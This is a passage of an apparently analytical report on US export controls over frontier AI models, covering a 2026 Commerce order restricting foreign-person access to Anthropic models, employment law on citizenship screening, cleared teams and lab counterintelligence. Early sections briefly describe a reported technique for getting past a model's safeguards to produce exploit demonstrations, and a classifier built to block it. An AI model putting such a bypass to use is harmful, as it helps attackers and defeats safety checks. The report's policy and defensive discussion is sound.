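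Lutnick cited that second risk because he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relayed another explanation, that officials suspected someone in China had already gained access.

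Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

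The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have approved the model on Tuesday and changed their minds by Friday.

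Anthropic had the better evidence on the technical question. It later ran the Amazon tests on other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This undercuts the reason for singling out Fable 5, but the government may still have been right to worry about the more capable model underneath, which a more serious bypass might have exposed.

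### The legal doubts

Lawyers questioned almost every step of the government's reasoning. Mayer Brown observed that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify the listed items that the models were supposedly needed to develop or use. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign persons worldwide. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fears about foreign military intelligence. Those fears support keeping the models from Chinese spies but give little reason to keep them from Canadian employees.

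The procedure was also unusual. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House members from each party asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

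Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the letter had a plausible legal framework, at least compared with the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He also distinguished the weights from access to the running model, which matters most for employees. The government's case was strongest for engineers who handle the weights and weakest for customers, who never do. An employee who only prompts the model is in a position closer to the customer's.

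He saw a practical problem with the stronger case. Controlling the weights could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### Which employees the letter covered

Many accounts said the letter barred every "foreign national," a term that includes green-card holders. Anthropic used that term in its June 12 statement and said it covered the company's own employees. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) referred to the company's "non-citizen employees." A manager who relied on either description could have denied access to people whose access was not restricted by law.

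Green-card holders at Anthropic did not need a license under the Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Harvard Law Review found that the letter relied on the definition of "foreign person" in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which excludes U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents. Mayer Brown likewise describes the license requirement as applying to any "foreign person." Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* quotes the legal term but wrongly explains it as meaning non-citizen employees.

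The confusion led to at least one false rumor, that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, could not use the model he was working on. IBTimes UK reported that he has a green card and was exempt, but wrote in its headline that he had been locked out.

### Two weeks without the models

Anthropic's foreign-person employees lost access to both models for two weeks, though they could still use the company's older models. It is harder to establish how this affected their work. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, summarizing a New York Times report, described panic inside the company and internal discussions full of questions about the threat and the planned stock-market listing. Nearly a week after the order, many workers still had little idea why the government had acted.

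During the same weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic has not said whether foreign researchers helped build it, or how they could have tested it against a model they were not allowed to use. Losing those researchers did not stop the company from finishing the work, but it may have slowed the repair, as Rozenshtein had warned.

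Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic's "foreign national employees" and a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license. It did not change the rules for Fable 5, the version built for the public with more safeguards, so for four more days Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license to use it.

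On June 30, the department lifted the remaining controls on both deemed and ordinary exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about attacks on its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic may therefore be able to cut off only foreign users if it receives a similar letter. That would spare most customers but make it easier for the government to impose the same restriction again.

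### The earlier idea of barring foreign staff

The letter alarmed other labs because their foreign employees were in the same position. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that the labs feared a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to Just Security's summary, The Information also reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Objections from the industry kept the idea out of the executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2.

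*The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) uses the same report to describe OpenAI's reaction. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a weekend message that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said that much about the action against Anthropic was still unclear.

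The account of the earlier proposal rests on The Information's reporting, and the summaries do not name the officials or explain how far the idea got. The account is plausible because the Anthropic letter briefly imposed on one company's staff what the proposal would have imposed on every company's. But the letter is weak evidence that officials were carrying out the proposal. It followed a dispute over a particular security flaw, and two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before he restored public access. An administration whose main aim was to remove foreign staff would more likely have restored public access first.

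### Technology control plans

Employers in other industries have been subject to the deemed-export rule for decades. Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities employ foreign engineers under technology control plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

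At a frontier lab, management would first have to put someone in charge who can stop a project. That person needs a list of the technology that is or may be controlled, and an up-to-date record of which employees are foreign persons and which countries count for each of them. The lab then sets permissions in its computer systems to match, and restricts some rooms. It trains staff to recognize controlled material, and audits whether the permissions still fit the people. (The record has to be built carefully, because hiring law limits how an employer may use citizenship.)

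Just Security recommends that labs log the inputs and outputs of their internal models. An ordinary plan relies on access logs, which show who opened a stored file. These logs are not enough for an AI model because the controlled information may not exist until an employee asks a question.

Suppose a German engineer on a work visa asks an unreleased model for help with a radar simulation. The system would record her identity, the model version, her question and the answer. An automated filter might flag the answer because of its subject. An export specialist would then decide whether the material is already public, whether the EAR or the ITAR covers it, and whether she needed a license to see it. If she did, the lab could restrict her access, look for similar cases, and use the log to prepare a voluntary disclosure to the government.

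Khawam and Schnabel say that classifying a piece of technical information typically takes hours of expert work. If each flagged answer took three hours, forty a week would occupy three specialists full-time, and a large lab's models produce far more text than any team could read. A lab would therefore have to set its filter to flag only the most worrying subjects, and would miss some controlled answers.

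The lab has to apply for a separate license for each employee and keep her away from the controlled work while it waits. State employment law can also complicate screening. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally disclose the inquiry, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks on foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

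The logs are also a risk because they hold a lab's most sensitive questions and answers in one place. A spy would want them, and a foreign engineer who maintains the logging system could receive a deemed export by reading them. The lab needs to restrict the logs at least as tightly as the models.

A log also cannot prevent a violation, because the release happens as soon as the engineer reads a controlled answer. Blocking doubtful answers until a specialist approves them would solve this, but would make the model nearly useless for fast research. Some releases never pass through the model at all. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists debugging sessions and design discussions over Zoom among the ways that staff can share controlled military technology.

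Automated agents make it harder to track who receives controlled technology. A company's internal tools may send requests to a controlled model without the employee choosing or knowing it. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace these connections, including those that switch automatically to the newest model. A lab has to do the same with its own software, or a foreign engineer could reach a restricted model through a coding assistant that runs under someone else's permissions.

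Chinese nationals are the hardest case because a lab often cannot know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR, which might allow a license, or the ITAR, which in practice will not. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some safety tests, while letting them use the model for everything else. This compromise is reasonable as long as controlled answers are rare in ordinary use. It will become harder to justify as models get better at engineering, because more everyday questions will produce answers that a specialist would want to check.

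No plan would have let Anthropic's foreign staff keep working on the evening of June 12, because the letter required a license for the models as a whole, however carefully the company screened people or logged their questions. Good records would have helped a little. The company had 90 minutes to comply, so it needed to know at once which employees were foreign persons and which had foreign passports but didn't count as foreign persons because they held green cards.

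## What hiring law lets a lab ask about citizenship

To record accurately which employees are foreign persons, a lab has to ask them about their status. Hiring law limits when the lab may ask, which documents it may demand and what it may do with the answers. Congress passed the main federal statute, section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, in 1986 as part of an immigration compromise that also penalized employers for hiring people without permission to work. Section 1324b reflected concern for American workers and for immigrants who did have permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*.

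### Whom the law protects

Section 1324b bans citizenship-status discrimination in hiring, recruitment and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and green-card holders, except green-card holders who put off applying for citizenship. They can usually apply after five years, so an engineer who has held a green card for seven years without applying has no claim against a lab that hires only citizens. Export law still treats her as a US person. A green-card holder who applies on time can also lose the protection if she has not become a citizen within two years of applying and is no longer actively pursuing citizenship. The government's processing time does not count toward the two years.

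Section 1324b does not protect people on work visas from citizenship discrimination, so it lets a lab turn away anyone who needs a visa sponsor. An older civil-rights law, section 1981 of title 42, may give some of them a claim. In *Juarez v. Northwestern Mutual* (2014), a federal court in New York let a non-citizen with a temporary work permit sue an insurer that hired only citizens and green-card holders.

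Even when a green-card holder is protected, the U.S. Code lets an employer prefer a citizen who is equally qualified. A lab can use this exception to choose between two finalists, but not to justify a rule that rejects green-card holders before comparing qualifications. Section 1324b's ban on citizenship discrimination also does not mention pay, promotion or project assignments, so a lab takes less risk under that section by moving a green-card holder off a project than by refusing to hire her.

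The law makes an exception for citizenship requirements that are imposed by law or a government contract, or that the Attorney General determines to be essential for doing business with a government agency. This exception clearly covers jobs that need a security clearance, since only citizens can hold one, but not a commercial customer's preference for American staff or a lab's own fear of spies.

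National origin is distinct from citizenship and refers to where a person or their ancestors came from, whatever passport they now hold. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers as large as the frontier labs from discriminating by national origin in hiring, promotions and assignments, and it protects visa holders too. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that requiring citizenship is not in itself national-origin discrimination, but that it can be unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A lab that hired British engineers on visas and rejected Chinese ones would risk a national-origin claim. If it needed an export license only for the Chinese engineers, it would have some defense, but only for jobs that actually involved the controlled technology.

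Title VII has its own security exception, which lets an employer reject someone who fails to meet a federal security requirement for the job, such as a clearance. The exception does not let a lab reject people born in China merely because the lab itself is suspicious of them.

### Asking about status without breaking the law

The U.S. Department of Justice tells employers not to say in job advertisements that export rules require a particular citizenship or immigration status, because those rules contain no hiring requirements. A lab may still ask questions to find out whether it needs an export license for someone. The department advises employers to ask only people whose jobs involve controlled technology, and to explain why they are asking.

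The lab should also keep these questions apart from Form I-9, which every US employer uses to check that a new hire may work. The worker chooses which documents to show for the form. A driver's license and a Social Security card can be enough, and they need not reveal her citizenship. If the lab insists on a passport or green card at that stage because it also wants to know her export status, it may be breaking the law. The department recommends storing the two sets of documents separately and keeping notes about export status off the form.

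In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle a discrimination case. Elkins (2023), in *U.S. and General Motors reach settlement in discrimination case*, reported that until at least September 2021 the company had made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The company did not need the passport for export compliance, because a green card already proves that its holder is a US person. The company had to drop the demand, revise its practices and train its staff, according to the National Law Review.

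The settlement concerned documents rather than an advertisement, so it is a warning even to labs that willingly hire green-card holders. A lab that receives an export letter will be tempted to demand everyone's passport within days. Covington (2024), a law firm that advises employers in national security work, noted that the department had continued to investigate companies that misread the export rules in ways that harmed non-citizens.

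### The suit against SpaceX

The government's most prominent case of this kind ended without a ruling on whether the employer had broken the law. In August 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice sued SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who also founded xAI. The department's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring* alleges that from at least September 2018 to May 2022, the company discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX had claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders.

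Refugees and people granted asylum are US persons, so the claim misstated the rules. Rocket work also did not seem to explain the whole policy, since the jobs at SpaceX included cooks, baristas and dishwashers.

The Justice Department brings these cases before its own administrative law judges, at the Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer (OCAHO). SpaceX responded by arguing in a federal court in Texas that this system was unconstitutional, and in November 2023 the court blocked the proceedings while it considered the argument, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. The case was on hold for more than a year. In February 2025, the Trump administration moved to drop it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* (2025).

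OCAHO's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) records that the government dismissed the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same case again. SpaceX had not yet filed an answer to the complaint. A lab therefore cannot cite the case as proof that a "citizens and green-card holders only" policy is lawful, and the statute has not changed. But the dismissal suggests that the current government has little interest in suing over such policies.

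### Whom the government now pursues

The Justice Department has focused on employers who favor visa holders over US workers. It relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025, and Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, called this work "a top priority".

In August 2026, OpenAI became the thirteenth employer to settle, agreeing to pay $3.2 million over its recruitment for green-card sponsorship, which requires an employer to first look in good faith for qualified US workers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the company left these jobs off its public careers page, made applicants mail paper applications, and advertised on the radio late at night. The settlement covered fewer than ten positions, so it came to more than $320,000 per position. The department said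 the sum reflected how lucrative the jobs were.

ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026) reported that the online grocery company settled similar claims for $5 million in October. An earlier settlement involved a company whose AI tool had written job advertisements open only to holders of certain visas. The department said it would not tolerate such discrimination "no matter who — or what — drafts a job advertisement".

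These cases matter to labs that want to keep foreign researchers, because a green card exempts a researcher from the deemed-export rule. A lab that sponsors a researcher for a green card must advertise the job to Americans in good faith, and may find a qualified American who wants it.

An applicant whom a lab rejects for not being a citizen has 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department. If the department has not brought a case within 120 days, she can generally take a claim of intentional discrimination to an administrative law judge herself. The statute sets small penalties of $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order, before adjustments for inflation. A judge can also order the lab to hire her and give her back pay.

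A worker who wins a citizenship discrimination case may still receive no money. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, described a case in which a judge fined Law Resources and the law firm Arnold & Porter $2,000 each for such discrimination. The fines went to the government, and the judge denied the worker back pay and damages.

A ruling in August 2026 made discriminatory job advertisements harder to challenge. The group US Tech Workers had complained about Boston Consulting Group's part in a Chicago jobs board for holders of H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled staff. The judge dismissed the complaint, holding that a discriminatory advertisement is not a violation on its own and counts only as part of a case about recruitment, rejection or dismissal. Thirteen House Republicans asked the Attorney General to review the decision, but he let it stand, according to IANS's *H-1B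 job ads not inherently discriminatory, US Justice Department upholds ruling* (2026). The complaint was about Americans, but the reasoning would also cover a refugee who sees a "citizens only" notice and never applies.

### Four versions of one advertisement

Suppose a lab wants to hire an engineer for radar-simulation software, some of which is export-controlled. The table classifies four ways to word the advertisement. "Unlawful" means the lab would break section 1324b by rejecting protected applicants for the stated reason.

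| Wording | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "US citizenship required. This job supports an Army contract that limits the work to citizens." | Lawful, if the contract says so | The exception covers government contracts |
| "US citizens only, because the work is subject to the EAR and ITAR." | Unlawful | Export law does not require citizenship |
| "Applicants must be citizens, US nationals, green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum, because the work is export-controlled." | Doubtful | It excludes nobody whom section 1324b protects, but goes against the Justice Department's advice |
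| "Open to anyone with permission to work in the United States. We may ask about your status to see whether we need an export license." | Lawful | It excludes nobody by status and explains the question |

The first version depends on a document that applicants cannot see. Anthropic's advertisement for public-sector engineers is similar, and it is lawful if a law or contract imposes the restrictions it cites. A lab that only hopes to win such a contract has a weaker legal case, because nothing yet requires it to hire citizens.

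The second version excludes green-card holders who could lawfully start work on the software immediately. Allowing green-card holders but not refugees would repeat the policy that led to a lawsuit against SpaceX.

The third version is the hardest to classify. It matches the export definition exactly, and a lab might have a practical reason for it, such as a project that cannot wait for a license. But the Justice Department advises employers not to use export rules to limit jobs by immigration status, and a rejected visa holder might sue under section 1981.

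The fourth version is the safest, provided the lab follows it in practice. Its open wording will not protect a lab that rejects every refugee who applies.

### California's background-check law

A lab that wants to know more than an applicant's status, such as whether she has undisclosed ties to a foreign government, may hire an outside investigator. In California, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. The Act covers reports on matters such as character, reputation and way of life. An employer is exempt from these duties when it orders a report because it already suspects the person of wrongdoing, but the exemption does not cover routine screening of new recruits.

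The law protects applicants from secret files and from mistakes they get no chance to correct. Foreign-influence checks are particularly prone to error because many Chinese names look identical in the Roman alphabet. An investigator could attribute a paper from a military university to the wrong Wei Zhang, and the candidate may be the only person who can notice the mistake.

Tom Lyons, the counter-espionage specialist who testified to the Senate, objects that the same disclosure would help a real spy. A report that linked a candidate to a Chinese recruitment program would show her what investigators had found and perhaps how. Even the initial notice would give her time to prepare. His objection is sound for that kind of report, but he does not show how often the law has actually stopped a check. A large lab can also have its own staff assess foreign ties, since the law's main duties apply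 to outside investigators. The lab must still generally give the candidate copies of any public records it collects.

Just Security sets out two ways to reduce the conflict. Under the first, the government would do the sensitive part of the check, keep the counterintelligence information, and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Under the second, Congress would override the disclosure rules in California and similar states only for defined sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place.

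A narrow override would be easier to contain, since most applicants would keep their rights. Government checks could draw on intelligence that no private investigator has, but a lab would find it hard to question a recommendation without seeing the basis for it. Neither change would by itself exempt a lab from the federal bans on discrimination. Candidates would also need some way to contest mistakes. Otherwise, an applicant for an unclassified lab job could be rejected on secret evidence, with less right of reply than a clearance applicant has.

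## How labs divide their staff for classified work

A lab can take on a classified contract even if some of its staff are ineligible to work on it. It can set up a small cleared team with a separate copy of the model and keep most of its researchers in their existing roles, whatever their citizenship.

### The cleared team and its rooms

At OpenAI, an Industrial Security team handles the administration of classified work. Its advertisement for a clearance administrator, *Personnel Security Specialist*, lists duties that include checking employees' clearances, requesting access to particular programs, arranging visits to government sites, and briefing people when they join or leave a program. The advertisement describes the workload as a "high-volume operational queue," which suggests that OpenAI now has more than a handful of cleared staff, though the company has not published a number.

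A more senior officer oversees the most closely held work. According to OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, this work includes sensitive compartmented information and special access programs, which require people to be on an approved list as well as hold the usual clearance. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility, access to compartmented information and a recent counterintelligence polygraph.

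The same officer oversees Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings that the government has accredited for handling this kind of intelligence. Their walls, doors and alarms have to meet government standards, and people normally leave their phones outside.

Some cleared employees work at the customer's site. OpenAI's *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government* would be based with clients in Maryland, and the advertisement lists experience with the NSA or similar cyber missions as strongly preferred. The company has also advertised for a support engineer to spend five days a week at a customer site in Los Alamos, New Mexico.

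### What crosses the boundary

The model usually starts as a commercial product. Researchers train it on the lab's ordinary computers, and the lab or its cloud provider then installs a copy on a network approved for classified information. The most sensitive networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. OpenAI describes the job of a Los Alamos support engineer as monitoring software in classified systems, fixing faults, and bringing new releases into air-gapped environments.

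Much less information leaves a classified network than enters it. When Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies in 2024, it said the model could read the agencies' files but not learn from them, so secrets in prompts would not end up in the weights. Prompts, answers and logs that contain classified information stay on the network unless an authorized person releases them.

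Dividing staff by clearance makes faults hard to fix. Suppose the model misreads a table in a Secret report. A cleared engineer can see the mistake but cannot send the report to the researchers who trained the model. She might instead send them an invented, unclassified table that triggers the same mistake. Researchers on work visas could then help correct the model, and the lab would move the new version into the classified system. If she can't reproduce the fault with unclassified material, the researchers may get only a vague description of it.

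The boundary lets foreign researchers work on a model that US spies use. It would be much harder to maintain if a lab trained a model on classified documents, because the model might later reproduce them. The government would probably treat the resulting weights as classified, and anyone who worked on them directly would need a clearance.

Federal policy could push in that direction. According to CSIS, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to have its national laboratories develop AI models with industry, partly by preparing decades of scientific data for training. The data need not be classified, but three of the participating laboratories work on nuclear weapons. CSIS also warns that the unclassified systems around such projects are less well protected, so someone trying to steal commercial AI secrets might also find clues about nuclear work.

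### How the companies organize government work

Anthropic has separate models for classified work as well as separate staff. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, available only to people who work in classified environments. The company said these models refused less often when given classified material and were better at reading intelligence and defense documents.

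Anthropic's job advertisements divide its staff into more than two groups. A solutions architect, who helps agencies fit Claude into their systems, must already hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information (TS/SCI), according to *Solutions Architect, National Security* (2026). An engineer who builds government products must be a US citizen but needs no clearance, according to *Software Engineer, Public Sector*. These engineers can probably do most of their work in an ordinary office, with occasional help from someone who can enter a classified one.

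OpenAI calls its government business OpenAI for Government. In February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, but only in cloud environments, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government use the models and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

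In 2022 Google set up a separate subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell to US government bodies and schools. Google also offers a version of its cloud that runs on disconnected machines, and the government has authorized it for Secret and Top Secret work. Google's Gemini models can run on this version, so Google DeepMind's researchers in London can improve Gemini without joining the classified work. The subsidiary still depends on software written by uncleared engineers elsewhere in Google.

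Meta needed hardly any cleared staff to supply its Llama models to defense users. It had published the models' weights, and in November 2024 it gave US national security agencies and their contractors permission to use them. The agencies and contractors could install the models themselves, but they had to find their own experts when something went wrong.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has become more involved in xAI's government work. Its *Member of Technical Staff* job listing is for engineers to deploy "Starshield AI," which includes the Grok models, for federal agencies. Starshield was already the name of SpaceX's government satellite business.

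### Which jobs carry a restriction

The table sorts 17 job advertisements by the strictest condition in each. The advertisements came from searches for clearance and ITAR terms, so they overrepresent restricted jobs and cannot show what share of any lab's openings are restricted. None are for jobs at Google or Meta.

| Strictest condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active clearance required | 1 | 1 | 0 |
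| Clearance to be obtained after hiring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active clearance listed among a good candidate's qualities | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| US citizenship required, clearance an advantage | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ITAR clause | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 17 jobs require citizenship or a clearance, or list a clearance among a good candidate's qualities. All nine involve deploying models for government customers or running the security program. The four OpenAI jobs in the third row include the clearance administrator and the cyber engineer. The other two are the *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, who builds software with defense and intelligence customers, and the *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community*, who manages such projects.

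OpenAI's wording leaves some room for applicants without a clearance, but perhaps not much in practice. The cyber engineer works at the client's site and should have a full-scope polygraph as well as a clearance. Someone waiting eight months for a clearance could do little of that job.

SpaceX lets engineers hired as *Member of Technical Staff, Special Programs* start before they have the Top Secret clearance that the job requires, but warns that it may change or end their employment if they cannot get one. The job's ITAR clause allows green-card holders, who are not eligible for that clearance. A green-card holder could therefore meet the export-control requirement, start work, and later lose the job for lack of a clearance.

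Only some evaluation work, meaning tests of what a model can do and how safely it does it, requires classified information. The cyber engineer designs tests of whether OpenAI's tools work in a customer's operations, and needs to see those operations. OpenAI's *Head of Government Cyber Integration* advises on testing with the NSA, Cyber Command and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. An engineer who tests the public version of the same model for coding mistakes does not need classified information.

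Most pretraining research, which builds a model's general abilities from huge amounts of data, doesn't need it either. The three unrestricted jobs in the sample are consistent with this. All are at xAI, and two involve training models.

### xAI's foreign staff after the SpaceX merger

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. It renamed the business SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceX's rockets fall under the ITAR, so the merger raised the question of whether xAI's foreign staff would lose access to their own work.

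There is no public sign that they did. The ITAR restrict particular technical data, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not turn Grok into military technology. SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, but Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* explains that companies often choose this structure to reduce taxes and limit legal liability, so it isn't evidence of a plan to protect foreign employees.

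*XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*, Briefly's summary of a Business Insider report, says that a memo at the time of the merger told xAI employees they could not open SpaceX's internal sites or work directly with SpaceX staff without approval. The stated reason was the rules on sharing defense and space technology. The restriction covered everyone at xAI, including US citizens.

SpaceX employees might be allowed to use xAI's internal tools, which could create an export-control problem. If a rocket engineer pasted controlled design data into an xAI tool, a foreign xAI engineer who read the tool's logs could receive military technical data without a license.

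The company's job advertisements suggest it continued to recruit foreign researchers. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a July advertisement for work on the software that trains its models, has no citizenship or export condition. Neither does SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff*, which is for the Grok chat product.

SpaceXAI's other *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement from June, gives a reference number and asks for five years of "progressive post-baccalaureate experience." That phrasing is typical of the notices that employers publish when they sponsor a foreign worker for a green card. If this was such a notice, the company was trying to keep a language-model researcher from abroad four months after the merger.

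The ITAR clause also appears in postings for less obvious roles, including SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer*, *Senior Employment Counsel*, *Legal Operations Specialist* and *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)*, and SpaceXSI's *Program Manager, Prohibited & Regulated Content*. The full version, which SpaceX uses for its special programs job, requires applicants to be US persons or eligible for State Department authorization. A British lawyer on a work visa might meet that condition, but a Chinese lawyer on the same visa almost certainly could not, because the State Department's policy is to refuse authorization for Chinese nationals.

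It seems odd to apply a military export rule to a child-safety analyst but not to someone who trains the model. Lawyers and security engineers may serve the whole company and come across rocket data, which would explain the clause in their advertisements. That explanation is weaker for content moderators, and the company may have copied its standard text into their advertisements. Without advertisements for the same jobs from before February, nobody can tell whether the merger introduced the clause.

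The memo also dates from the week of the merger, when xAI expected to keep its own name. The two businesses have since grown closer, and the company may have changed the access rules.

### Counterintelligence staff and closed offices

The labs have also hired people to protect their unclassified work. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 through about mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

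Together the two labs went from 23 such hires to 55 in less than a year. Both companies were growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, and the total depends on which job titles Revelio counts. Not all of these people investigate colleagues. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineers track outside hacking groups, while its "internal risk" staff deal with employees, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

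Huxiu also compares two OpenAI job advertisements. In early 2024 the company wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US clearance, and offered $230,400 to $500,000. The newer job is more senior, so the salaries aren't directly comparable. The clearance might allow the investigator to receive classified warnings about foreign spies, and requiring it favors former government employees.

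Former officials also hold more prominent posts. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024. Constantin reported that in 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Nakasone's appointment gives the intelligence world a more direct say than the other roles do, because board members vote on how the company is run, a power that advisory councils normally lack.

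Some labs have also changed their offices to restrict access. Constantin, summarizing the Financial Times, described turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, where private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

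These barriers resemble those around classified work, but access depends on a person's project instead of their citizenship. A Chinese researcher on Meta's superintelligence team can enter a building that a US-born vice-president needs permission to visit. Of the two, only the vice-president could apply for the clearance needed to enter a SCIF.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Separating cleared from uncleared staff works only if the cleared staff understand the work they supervise. This was a problem at Microsoft. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that the company had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Those engineers could not access the systems directly, so Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered commands for them.

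An engineer abroad would describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would copy the engineer's commands into the government system. Some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned not much more than minimum wage. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work was not malicious but couldn't tell. The arrangement met the rule about who could have access, even though the escorts often could not judge what the commands would do.

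Microsoft replied that its escorts received training and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, and ProPublica did not show that anyone in China had exploited the arrangement. Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered an outside audit, and in December 2025 President Trump signed a defense law barring people based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from the Pentagon's cloud.

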